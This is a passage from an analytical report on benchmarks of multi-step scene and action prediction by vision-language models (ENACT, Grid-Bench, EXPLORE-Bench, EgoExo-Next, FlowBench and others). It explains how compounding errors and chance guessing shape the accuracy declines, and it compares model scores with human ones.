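Training on physical tasks may help a little. Cosmos-Reason1, a 7-billion-parameter Nvidia model trained this way, does better on long sequences than most models of its size, but its forward score still drops from 56.3% at three images to 24.9% at ten.

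Two of the 30 models date from 2024 and the rest from 2025, the newest from August. Scores for the frontier models of 2026 do not seem to have been published. They could be much higher, given GPT-6's lead over other models on the hardest questions in EgoExo-Next. An ENACT Challenge at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, ranks entrants on a held-out set of questions. Entrants may train their models on ENACT data first, so the rankings will reflect how well a model can learn this task, whereas the original scores show what models can do without such training.

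### The advantage of the inverse task

Most models are better at ordering actions (the inverse task) than at ordering images (the forward task). Gemini 2.5 Pro's inverse score is 2 points above its forward score with three images and 20 points above it with ten. For GPT-5, the difference grows from 2 points to 8. People do about equally well on both tasks. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across models, but there are exceptions, such as Idefics3-8B, a small open-weight model that does worse on the inverse task at every length.

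ENACT attributes the inverse task's advantage to models being better at reasoning back over events in words than at simulating in images what comes next. The models might simply benefit from familiar English phrases, so the team gave InternVL3.5 a set of 2,304 questions in three versions, with the actions written in English, as formal symbols or as emoji. Averaged over the eight lengths, the inverse task kept its advantage in all three versions, but the gap shrank from 7.5 points with English to 4.4 with symbols and 3.9 with emoji. Familiar wording may therefore account for part of the advantage.

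Another possible cause, present in all three versions, is that the shuffled actions contain clues to their order. In one inverse question, the robot takes hold of a frying pan in one action and lets go of it on the burner in another. A model can work out which comes first without looking at the images. The forward task offers no such shortcut, because its actions are already in order. Running the inverse task without images would show how much of the advantage comes from these clues.

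The advantage also disappeared in one of the control experiments, where the team built a smaller set of questions in which a change in contact between objects could also produce a key frame. InternVL3.5 averaged 54% on both tasks. Its accuracy still fell steeply with length, from 90% at three images to 34% (forward) and 28% (inverse) at ten. The decline with length is therefore the more robust finding.

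### What kinds of errors GPT-5 makes

The models return only a list of numbers, so the team reconstructs their errors by comparing the changes an answer implies at each step with the true changes. It then sorts the mismatches into five types.

| Type of error | What the answer implies | Forward | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A change that did not happen at that step | 43.9% | 41.8% |
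| Omission | No sign of a change that did happen | 37.1% | 41.8% |
| Polarity inversion | The right change in reverse, such as closing for opening | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| Entity substitution | The right change to the wrong object | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Predicate substitution | The right object with the wrong kind of change | 0.3% | 1.9% |

Hallucination and omission together make up 81% of GPT-5's errors in the forward task and almost 84% in the inverse task. Wang and colleagues take the hallucinations as a sign that models rely on expectations learned from text instead of the images, and the omissions as a sign that they lose track of objects.

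The counts are weak evidence for either reading, because one wrong choice often produces both an omission and a hallucination. In one example, the robot takes hold of a microwave, but GPT-5's order implies that the microwave switches on at that step. The analysis counts the missing grip as an omission and the switched-on microwave as a hallucination, although GPT-5 put an image in the wrong place and did not describe an imaginary event. In the inverse task, omissions and hallucinations have equal shares of 41.8% because of the method. The answer contains the same actions as the reference in a different order, so every change missing from one step appears as an extra change at another.

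For people and for all four models in this analysis, errors concentrate on changes in where objects are and what the robot is holding. People make far fewer errors than the models.

### Real video, rendering, camera and hands

To test whether the results depend on simulated images, the team filmed activities in a kitchen, at a dinner table and at a workspace, and wrote the scene graphs by hand. This gave 960 questions, 60 for each task at each length. InternVL3.5's forward accuracy was 80.0% at three images, 49.0% at six and 25.7% at ten, close to its scores in the simulator. Its inverse accuracy fell from 90.0% to 26.9%. The decline therefore doesn't depend on simulated images, at least for this model.

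The style of the images made no statistically significant difference to accuracy either. The team tested GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, on 300 questions in each of several settings, including a more accurate lighting method, a cruder one without reflections, and versions that an image generator had made to look like photographs. With only 50 questions per task and length, however, the experiment could have missed small effects.

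The camera's position and lens mattered more. A much wider field of view or a fisheye lens significantly lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy at every length tested. Raising the camera by half a metre from its usual 1.75 metres reduced its accuracy in the forward task by 13 points, but lowering the camera by 25 centimetres had no significant effect. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell by more than 5 points in the same unusual settings, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

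They interpret this as a bias towards human-like views, which dominate models' training images. That is plausible, but a wider lens also makes each object smaller, and they scaled every image to 512 by 512 pixels. Some of the loss may come from missing detail, in which case people would also do worse on these images.

Changing the robot's colour, even to a human skin tone, had no significant effect, but which hand it used seemed to matter. In the forward task, GPT-5 mini's answers replaced 9.4% of left-hand changes with right-hand ones, and 4.7% of right-hand changes with left-hand ones. In the inverse task, the figures were 18.6% and 9.5%. The team calls this a right-handed bias and compares it to human handedness.

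The mix of questions may explain much of the difference. The standard errors that Wang and colleagues report imply that right-hand changes are roughly 1.7 times as common as left-hand ones. If a model swaps a left-hand action with a right-hand one, it makes one error for each hand, but that error is a larger share of the smaller left-hand group. An unbiased model would therefore also appear biased toward the right hand. The human annotators' answers show the same apparent bias.

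### Limits of the design

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scene graphs leave out the fine detail of movement. A graph can record that the robot is holding a knife, but not the firmness of its grip or the knife's angle and speed. A high score on ENACT would therefore not show that a model can predict how a stack of plates will wobble or where a dropped spoon will land. They chose this level of detail because it suits models that work with language, and because robotics researchers already use such relations to define when a task is complete.

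ENACT also notes that its control experiments cover only a few models and a small part of the data, because running the models is expensive. The paper does not train any model on its benchmark to see how quickly it would improve.

ENACT also leaves out video generators, the systems that engineers most often call world models. The team says that the videos often break physical laws and that scoring them fairly would often require costly studies with human judges. The closest model ENACT tests is BAGEL, an open-weight model that can both interpret and generate images. BAGEL took the same ordering test as the other models, without generating images, and its forward score fell from 30.2% at three images to 15.9% at ten.

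## Why accuracy falls with the number of steps, and when the human lead shrinks

Accuracy on long sequences can fall for three reasons. Errors compound, so a small chance of failure at each step adds up. Guessing works less often because there are more possible answers. Each step may also become harder, for example if the images look more alike or the relevant fact appeared much earlier in the sequence. The first two would lower a model's score even if it handled the ninth step as well as the first, so only the third means that the model gets worse at following a scene as the sequence grows.

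### Compounding and chance

If a test-taker gets each step right with probability q, independently of the other steps, and one mistake spoils the answer, the probability of getting n steps right is

q^n

Suppose people get 98% of steps right and a model gets 90%. People lead by 8 points on one step, by 45 on nine and by 55 on nineteen, where their lead is largest. The lead then shrinks to 36 points at 50 steps and 13 at 100, because people's score is falling too. A change in the lead therefore doesn't show that the model is getting worse from step to step or catching up with people.

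Someone who orders k images at random has a 1 in k! chance of getting the whole order right, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. In ENACT, k is one less than the number of images, so chance accuracy falls from 50% with three images to 4.2% with five, 0.8% with six and 0.02% with eight. In a multiple-choice test with four options, such as EgoExo-Next, chance accuracy is 25% whatever the number of steps.

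Chance also affects ENACT's pairwise accuracy, the share of single steps that pass, but by different amounts in the two tasks. A step in the forward task passes only if the images on both sides of it are in the right place, so a random order gets about 2/k² of the steps right, or 2.5% with nine images to arrange. A step in the inverse task depends on only one action, so a random order gets 1/k right, or 11% with nine actions. Both figures assume that only the true image or action passes. Ordering mistakes also lower the score more in the forward task. Swapping two neighbouring images in mid-sequence makes three steps fail, while swapping two neighbouring actions makes two fail.

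The scoring therefore explains only part of the inverse task's growing advantage in pairwise accuracy. On ENACT's real videos, InternVL3.5 got the whole order right for 38% of six-image sequences in the inverse task and 13% in the forward task, although chance is the same for both.

### A worked example from ENACT

Results on the same real videos show how much of the drop in accuracy compounding errors and chance can explain. The table gives Wang and colleagues' figures for the share of forward sequences that InternVL3.5 put fully in order, with 60 questions at each length. This report adds two columns of predictions, each from a simple calculation that starts with the score at three images.

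| Images | Observed | Predicted from compounding alone | Predicted from compounding and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% | 28% |
| 6 | 13% | 46% | 16% |
| 7 | 8% | 39% | 9% |
| 8 | 3% | 34% | 5% |
| 9 | 0% | 29% | 3% |
| 10 | 0% | 25% | 1% |

The model's accuracy falls faster than compounding alone predicts. A three-image sequence has two steps, so the model's score of 73.3% implies an accuracy per step of q = √0.733, or about 0.856. Compounding alone would then give 0.856⁴ ≈ 54% at five images (four steps) and 0.856⁷ ≈ 34% at eight (seven steps). The model scored 33% and 3%. The small sample doesn't account for the difference, because the three-image score has a margin of error of about 11 points, and even the bottom of that range would give 19% at eight images, where the model got 2 of 60 right.

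However, that calculation counts lucky guesses as skill. With three images there is only one decision to make, and half of all guesses are right. Suppose instead that the model recognises the right next image with probability r, and otherwise picks at random from the m images it has not yet placed. It then picks correctly with probability

r + (1 − r)/m

The score at three images gives r = 0.467. With r fixed at that value, the last column shows the product of the probabilities of all the picks, which is close to the observed score at every length.

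With sixty questions per length, the fit can only be loose. GPT-5's scores in the simulator are a better test because they come from at least 500 questions per length. It scored 80.6% at three images, which gives r = 0.612 and predicts 29% at six images and 5.7% at ten. Its actual scores were 33.6% and 5.0%.

For these two models, compounding and chance are enough to produce roughly the observed decline. That doesn't prove the steps are equally hard at every length. Longer sequences take more frames from the same recording, so neighbouring frames lie closer together. In a recording with 30 key frames, neighbouring images are on average about eight key frames apart in a three-image sequence and three apart in a ten-image one. Closer frames are harder to tell apart because they look more alike, but each action is simpler because less happens between them. These two effects may partly cancel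 out.

### Why people's accuracy stays flat

The calculation that fits the two models fits people poorly. People scored 90.4% at three images, which gives r = 0.808 and predicts 57% at six images and 28% at ten, but they actually scored 85.7% and 84.0%. Much of the widening gap in ENACT therefore arises because people's accuracy falls less than compounding errors would predict, not because the models' accuracy falls faster than compounding and chance predict.

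ENACT doesn't explain the flat human curve, but the task format may. People can go back over an order and correct it. In the kitchen question with the knife and the pineapple, someone who mixes up the two images of the knife on the countertop will later see a whole pineapple after the step that dices it, and can then swap the two images. If an image seems to fit in two places, they can put it where no other image fits. A longer sequence allows more mistakes but also provides more clues for catching them.

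People's errors fit this explanation. At ten images, the sequences that people get wrong contain on average 2.7 wrong steps out of nine, about as many as one swap of neighbouring images would cause. GPT-5's failed sequences contain about five. People seem to make isolated slips that they overlook, while GPT-5 more often gets the order wrong over a long stretch.

Someone who compares finished images with a list of actions can check the images' order without having to imagine the ninth scene from the first. An experiment could test this explanation by showing people the candidate images for one step at a time and not letting them change earlier choices. If their accuracy then fell as the number of steps grew, the flat curve would reflect good checking more than an ability to predict many steps ahead.

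### Prediction without images

A system that predicts freely has no finished scenes to check its predictions against. If it also starts each prediction from the last one, a mistake becomes part of the scene. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* by planting a false fact in a model's written description of a text environment. The false fact carried forward when the model predicted one step at a time, but its effect faded when the model wrote out the changes for the whole series of actions in one pass.

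The same study kept the final scene fixed and moved the starting point further back, so that only the distance between them varied. This avoids a common flaw in comparisons by length, which is that short and long questions usually end in different scenes, some harder to predict than others.

*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes perception from the problem by giving a language model a grid of about 250 cells as a list of coordinates and values, together with exact rules and a series of events. The model has to return the complete final grid. An event might recolour a connected region, reflect part of the grid or slide objects until something blocks them, so its effect depends on what earlier events did. Guessing the whole grid correctly is practically impossible however many events there are, so chance plays no part in the decline in accuracy.

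The models could reason at length before answering but could not run programs or use other tools. Each model got 192 grids for each number of events. The table shows how often four of the six models returned a perfect grid, and the accuracy that compounding predicts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did best. Neither people nor OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 models were tested.

| Events | GPT-5.6 Sol | Compounding prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet | Kimi K2.5 | MiniMax M2.5 |
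|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| 8 | 76% | 68% | 47% | 17% | 16% |
| 16 | 45% | 46% | 32% | 9% | 6% |
| 32 | 30% | 22% | 18% | 3% | 3% |
| 64 | 13% | 5% | 7% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls steeply as events are added, but no more steeply than we would expect if its single-event error rate compounded. Again, we don't need to assume that later steps are harder for it. It copied all 192 grids correctly when there were no events, so reading and writing the grid were not the obstacle.

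GPT-5.6 Sol does better than predicted at 64 events partly because the kinds of event differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a success rate of 99% per event on half of all tasks and 91% on the other half. The average is 95%, which would give a 4% success rate over 64 events (0.95⁶⁴) if all tasks were equally hard. Instead, the model would complete 26% of the sequences, nearly all of them from the easier half. GPT-5.6 Sol's results show the same pattern, since 24 of its 25 perfect grids at 64 events came from two of the eight kinds of task. Another reason is that many of the later events are simple changes to a single cell, while the first event never is.

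Accuracy on one-event tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on longer ones. With one event, Claude 5 Sonnet, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 score within 7 points of one another, and Claude scores lowest. With eight events, Claude is about 30 points ahead. Longer tasks can also reveal differences too small to see after one event. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 62 of 64 one-event tasks on two-dimensional grids and 61 of 64 on four-dimensional ones. With 16 events, it solved 49 on two-dimensional grids and 17 on four-dimensional ones.

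Some of the decline comes from responses without a valid grid rather than from wrong predictions. At 64 events, 134 of Claude's 192 responses contained no valid grid, and Xu and colleagues count these as failures. Of the 58 valid grids, 14 were perfect.

Scoring only perfect answers also hides how much a model still gets right. At 64 events, GPT-5.6 Sol's valid grids had 82% of their cells correct on average, compared with 51% for copying the starting grid. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored nearly the same at eight events, but on the grids that both got wrong, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax had 67.

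### What a transformer can track without writing steps down

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long sequences. Nearly all current language models and VLMs are transformers or contain parts of one. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer input doesn't get more layers, which limits how many operations the transformer can do in sequence. Tracking a scene can require a long sequence of operations, since each event changes the result of the one before. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, because the layers run again for each new token and can use what it has already written.

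William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in work that includes *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer of fixed depth that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is. The class NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows the number of layers to grow slowly with the length of the input. Most theorists believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

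In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Tiedong Liu and Wee Sun Lee connect this limit to video. They ask whether identical objects that swap places all end up where they began, which requires working out the combined effect of all the swaps. In 1989 David Barrington showed that, for five objects, this problem is among the hardest in NC¹. Liu and Lee prove that a video can represent any such series of swaps. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no fixed-depth transformer can track five or more identical objects through videos of every length without writing intermediate steps.

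The theorem concerns sequences of unlimited length with at least five objects, so it has little bearing on a short game. With two cups, for example, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a transformer can in principle work out at once. Yet the models that Liu and Lee tested did little better than chance with two, three or four cups, and their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap, so some other weakness must be responsible.

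A solution may exist that training fails to find. Liu and Lee trained a small VLM on 500 videos of the cup game, giving it only the correct final answers. After 60 passes through the videos, it still did no better than guessing. But when they trained Molmo2, an open-weight model that can already trace objects in video, to write down the object's coordinates every half second before answering, it got 91% of the questions right. Liu and Lee suggest that human eye movements do something similar, updating the object's position as the game goes on, though they did not test this.

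Some kinds of change are also harder to track than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds and tests them with written updates to variables, in formats such as code and spreadsheet cells. The household examples in the table are only illustrations. The last column covers Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

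| Kind of update | Household example | Accuracy of the four frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes once set | A diced pineapple stays diced | High |
| A new value replaces the old one | A cup moves from the table to a shelf | High |
| The new value depends on the old one | Pressing a switch turns a lamp on if it was off, and off if it was on | Falls to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
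| Two things exchange values | Two identical cups change places | Falls to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

A model needs only the last update when each new value replaces the old one, but it needs every update when each new value depends on the one before. These frontier models can write out intermediate steps, but that alone doesn't guarantee success on very long inputs.

Network design also matters. In the same study, small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 updates never fully learned the exchanges, even at those lengths. Recurrent networks trained the same way, which carry a stored state from one token to the next, learned them perfectly, and one version still handled sequences about ten times as long.

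None of this explains the results on ENACT. Its longest sequences have nine actions, far fewer than the number at which these frontier models fail. Most of the changes are also easier kinds, such as opening a fridge or putting down a bowl.

### EXPLORE-Bench: a smaller lead on longer sequences

On EXPLORE-Bench, which gives the test-taker one photograph and a list of actions, people's lead shrinks as the list gets longer. Yu and colleagues call a sequence of 11 to 99 actions short, 100 to 199 medium and 200 to 694 long. People had unlimited time and answered a sample of 100 questions. The scores below, out of 100, are for those questions.

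| | Short (52 questions) | Medium (37) | Long (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.6 | 57.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 53.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 52.0 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.2 | 49.8 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.4 | 48.4 | 47.0 |

As the sequences get longer, people's lead over the best model at each length shrinks from 7.7 points to 6.3 and then 3.5. People's accuracy falls 10 points between the short and long sequences, while Gemini 3 Pro's falls about 1.

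The long-sequence group has only 11 questions, so its figures are imprecise. If scores vary between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the human average has a margin of error of nearly 7 points. The true human lead on long sequences could be zero or as large as the lead on short ones.

If the narrowing is real, the scoring probably contributes to it. The overall score is

0.25 × objects + 0.35 × attributes + 0.40 × relations

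with each part on a scale from 0 to 100. It rewards every correct detail, so one mistake doesn't spoil the answer and errors don't compound as they do in ENACT. Many of the objects in the final scene may also look the same as at the start, in which case a good description of the photograph earns points without any prediction. The main results don't include a score for simply describing the photograph, which would show how many. Grid-Bench's comparison with copying serves this purpose.

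On long sequences, people still score higher than all four models on two of the three parts of the score, objects and their attributes. On the third, relations, such as which object is on or next to another, people score 49 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 53. On short sequences, people led Gemini 62 to 55.

The written list is also likely to help models most with relations. Moving an object replaces its old location, so the object's last mention in the list often gives its final location. A model has the whole list available and can pick out that mention among several hundred actions. A person has to search for it or remember it, and can get tired even with unlimited time. A long list therefore tests people's patience and memory for text as well as their foresight.

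The models may also have an advantage in wording. A Qwen model drafted the reference descriptions, and GPT-5.2 and then human annotators corrected them. Another Qwen model scores the answers for attributes and relations. Answers phrased in a similar style might score slightly higher. However, the scorer's correlation with human judges is 0.92, about the same as the correlation between two human judges.

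People's lead is much larger when the score focuses on what the actions caused. Yu and colleagues filmed 20 short sequences, averaging 17 actions each, that end with something wrong, such as a bottle lying on its side or a tap left running. People scored 4.65 out of 5 for describing the crucial detail, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 3.10. The lead on EXPLORE-Bench therefore depends at least as much on what the score measures as on the number of actions.

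### Predicting the scene in stages

Yu and colleagues also tested whether a model does better when it works through a long list in stages. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length unless prompted to. It scores 50.7 on the full benchmark when it predicts the final scene directly.

Asking the model for all the stages in a single answer made its score much worse, with a drop to 29.2 when the list was divided into 11 segments. The model described what had changed in each segment but left out what had stayed the same, so its account of the final scene was incomplete.

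The model did better when each segment had a separate request. Each request gave it the photograph, its own description of the scene so far and the next few actions, and asked it to describe the whole scene again. With 11 segments, the score rose to 52.3. Segments of ten actions each helped most on the long sequences, raising the score from 48.0 to 51.4. With fewer than seven segments, or with more than 25 actions in each, the model did worse than with no segments. Ovis2.5-9B, another open-weight model, gained 4.2 points on the full benchmark from 11 separate requests.

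This method feeds each prediction into the next, so smaller stages give errors more chances to build up, yet they worked better. The benefit of an up-to-date written record seems to have outweighed the added risk, at least for these two models. Smaller stages also require more computation. A list of 694 actions takes 70 requests in stages of ten.

The method that Wang, Gao and colleagues developed for text environments avoids both the missing details and the repeated requests. Their model writes only the changes, and an ordinary program applies them to the stored description, leaving everything else unchanged. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the method scored 12% higher at ten steps than the best method that worked directly from the raw history.

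## Proprietary and open-weight models compared with people

People lead the best AI model by 55 percentage points on one test from autumn 2026 and trail it by 13 on another. Proprietary models range from about 40 points ahead of open-weight models to slightly behind them. Scores on such tests do not seem to be out yet for the strongest public models of December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4), so the newest figures are for earlier models.

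People score lower than two proprietary models on one test, which comes from *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). The test-taker sees a picture, reads that one object moves a certain distance, and answers a question about the resulting scene, such as which of two other objects it would then be closer to. The real-scene questions use frames from videos of robot arms working at tables. On these, GPT-6 Astra got 89.9% right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 88.9% and people got 77.2%. Gemma-4-31B, the best open-weight model without special training, got 50.4%, compared with about 38% for guessing. Each question involves a single movement, so these scores are weak evidence of how well people or models predict longer sequences.

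The table lists these results alongside those of Li and colleagues on EgoExo-Next and of Yu and colleagues on EXPLORE-Bench. A minus sign means that the group expected to lead did worse.

| Test | People | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | People's lead over the best model | Proprietary lead over open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLORE-Bench, sample of 100 (March 2026) | 59.1 | Gemini 3 Pro, about 49 | Qwen3-VL-8B, 51.7 | 7.4 | about −2 |
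| EgoExo-Next, all questions (October 2026) | 98.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43.8 | Qwen3-VL-235B, 40.9 | 54.7 | 2.9 |
| EgoExo-Next, hardest quarter (October 2026) | 97.0 | GPT-6, 60.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B, 29.8 | 36.8 | 30.4 |
| FlowBench, real scenes (November 2026) | 77.2 | GPT-6 Astra, 89.9 | Gemma-4-31B, 50.4 | −12.7 | 39.5 |
| FlowBench, simulated rooms (November 2026) | 64.2 | GPT-6 Astra, 60.2 | LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B, 51.1 | 4.0 | 9.1 |

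People's 4-point lead in FlowBench's simulated rooms is within the margin of error, which is about 10 points on 120 human answers. GPT-6 Astra's lead on real scenes is more certain, but it may not hold beyond the twelve participants, who were all volunteers from the researchers' laboratory.

Some of the model's advantage there comes from estimating distances. Some questions depend on whether an object would be within a given number of centimetres of another, and two participants said that judging this from one picture felt unnatural. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra led people by 14 points on these questions and by 7 on questions about relative position. But people also predicted wrongly. They got 84% right when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed the answer, and Liu and colleagues conclude that people often answered as if nothing had moved.

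A broader comparison also finds fairly small gaps. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) compared six frontier models with the human scores that existing benchmarks report. GPT-6 Astra matched people on spatial reasoning in two dimensions (96.0 against 95.8) and came close on reasoning in three dimensions or across several views (89.6 against 94.1). Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model on video understanding, scoring 75.6 against 82.6 for people. These benchmarks mostly test what an image or video shows, not what comes next, which may be one reason the gaps are much smaller than on EgoExo-Next.

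### EgoExo-Next: a large gap that one model halved

EgoExo-Next's four subtasks differ in which camera the frames come from, the one on the person's head or the one filming that person. Each score below is an average over the indoor and outdoor questions.

| Subtask | What the test-taker sees | What to choose | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-235B | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
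| 1 (607 questions) | Four frames from the head camera | The next frame from the same camera | 98.8% | 53.8% | 55.0% | 54.7% | not tested |
| 2 (604) | One frame from either camera | The same moment from the other camera | 99.5% | 50.9% | 37.9% | 38.4% | not tested |
| 3 (665) | Four frames from the outside camera | The next frame from the same camera | 99.0% | 43.3% | 47.8% | 43.1% | not tested |
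| 4 (627) | Four frames from the head camera | The next frame from the outside camera | 97.0% | 27.3% | 31.9% | 27.5% | 60.2% |

Subtask 4 combines prediction with a change of viewpoint, and most models score little better on it than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-6 got 62% of the indoor questions and 58% of the outdoor ones right, compared with 33% and 31% for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 only on this subtask because of the cost, so its 60% average is not comparable with the 43.8% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged over all four subtasks.

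The wrong options make these percentages hard to read. In the three prediction subtasks, the number of candidates that come from after the last frame shown is one in a quarter of the questions, two in another quarter, three in another and four in the rest. The right answer is always the earliest of them. Someone who could tell perfectly whether a candidate comes before or after the last frame, but had no idea how far the action would have moved on, would have to guess among the later ones. The expected score would be

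(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 52%

GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B all score between 53% and 55% on subtask 1. A model could score this well just by telling before from after, though these models may be answering in some other way. GPT-6's 60% on subtask 4 is not much higher. Breaking down each model's score by the number of later candidates would show whether it can also judge how far the action has progressed. Li and colleagues give this breakdown for two simple programs that pick the candidate most similar to the last frame. Both programs average about 26.5%, so visual similarity alone is almost no help.

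The models use the frames they see. Five of them averaged 40.6% on the prediction subtasks with all four frames in order, 35.6% with only the last frame, and 31.7% with the frames shuffled. Over all subtasks, they fell to 26.3% when they saw only the candidates.

Li and colleagues took 200 questions from subtask 4, on which the same five models averaged 29.6%, and gave the models extra images. Adding the outside camera's view of the current moment raised the average to 43.2%. Adding instead the next frame from the head camera, which removes the need to predict, raised it to 41.7%. With both images, the average was 58.6%, even though the models only had to recognise a moment they could already see from the head camera. Much of this subtask's difficulty therefore comes from changing viewpoint, and GPT-6 may owe its higher score to better matching between cameras as much as to better prediction.

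### WorldCast: a score out of 100 with no human score beside it

The gap between proprietary and open-weight systems is wider when they have to draw what will happen next. On WorldCast, which Yan and colleagues published in October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 72.8, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 42.8, and the best open-weight system, SenseNova-U1, scored 20.1.

The weaker systems, whether open-weight or proprietary, also lose accuracy over successive pictures. In 195 cases that require four pictures, SenseNova-U1's accuracy falls from 42.6% on the first picture to 27.2% on the last, and Nano Banana Pro's falls from 67.7% to 48.7%. GPT-Image-2.5's accuracy stays roughly level.

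The results include no human score, so they say nothing about the distance to people. The number itself combines three grades that GPT-5.5 gives to each sequence, all from 0 to 3:

Score = (100 / 3) × (0.4 T + 0.4 C + 0.2 V)

T measures whether the sequence completes the task, C whether cause and effect are plausible, and V whether everything that should stay the same does. A score of 100 means that GPT-5.5 detected no flaws. A sequence that completes the task but has a minor flaw in each of the other respects (T = 3, C = 2, V = 2) scores 80. GPT-Image-2.5's 72.8 is therefore a quality rating, not the share of cases it solved or a percentage of human ability. No one has yet scored people under the same rules. A professional illustrator might get 95 or 70, so we don't know whether the system is behind people or ahead of them.

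The level of the scores also depends on the grader. When Yan and colleagues had other models grade the same pictures, GLM-5.3-Flash gave higher scores than GPT-5.5 did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower ones, but the order of the systems stayed much the same. Human judgment also supports the order. Six experts compared pairs of sequences without knowing which system had drawn them, and where most of them agreed on a winner, GPT-5.5 picked the same one at least 86% of the time. WorldCast is therefore better evidence of how the systems rank than of how good any of them is.

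### Visual Cipher Bench: strong on spatial puzzles, weak on the rest

A model can do very well at one kind of visual reasoning and fail at others. *Visual Cipher Bench* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 40 original puzzles, each consisting of one to three line drawings with no instructions. The models had an hour per puzzle and could write and run programs, but they got no feedback on their progress. Like WorldCast, the benchmark has no human score. Human experts checked only that each puzzle has a sound solution and a single answer.

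Each of the four categories has ten puzzles, and every model tried each puzzle three times. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra got 80% of its attempts right in spatial manipulation and simulation, which includes folding, rotating and projecting shapes. It got 13% right in logic and planning, 13% in decoding that depends on outside knowledge such as Morse code, and none in working out a rule from examples. No model scored above 13% in these last three categories at any setting.

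Only the spatial category has much to do with predicting a scene. In the others, the difficulty is often working out what the puzzle requires. When Hong and colleagues told three OpenAI models the rule behind a sample of the puzzles, accuracy on the rule-finding ones rose from 0% to 85%. The low scores in these categories are therefore weak evidence about multi-step prediction. The 80% score is also limited evidence, because a model that can run programs may compute how a cube folds without representing the folding internally.

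Three top models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5) did much better than all the others, and the results don't divide neatly between proprietary and open-weight models. The smaller proprietary models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each solved one puzzle in 120 attempts at their highest setting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all from Chinese developers, solved none in 120 attempts each.

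### Tests on which open-weight models come out ahead

Yu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher overall than Gemini 3 Pro on EXPLORE-Bench, where the test-taker describes the scene that a long list of actions would produce. Gemini did better on the longest lists. Other Qwen models were involved in the scoring, which may have helped Qwen3-VL-8B a little. But Qwen3-VL-8B also beat a proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6, on EgoExo-Next, by an average of 36.3% to 33.6%. Answers on that benchmark are single letters, so wording can't affect the score.

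*HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar upset from August 2026. In its test, a VLM steers a simulated human body through a house to find an object, walk up to it and, in about half of the 1,218 episodes, sit on it. Every half second, the model sees the view from the body's eyes and picks one of eight movements, such as walking, turning or sitting down. A separate program carries out the movement, so the model doesn't have to keep the body balanced. The test is closed-loop, and most models take about 80 steps per episode.

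| Model | Finds the object | Walks up to it and stops | Sits on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B (open-weight) | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, matches or beats every proprietary model except Gemini 3.1, though Gemini 2.5 finds the object marginally more often. The other four open-weight models sat on the target in at most 0.2% of episodes. Gemma may have had an advantage, because the team used it to compare different versions of the instructions, memory and checks that surround the model. If they chose the final version because Gemma did well with it, the other models were tested with a set-up that suited them less.

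The results include no human score. A person steering the body in the same way might find it harder than walking, because the body has no sense of touch and only the next picture can show that it has bumped into a sofa.

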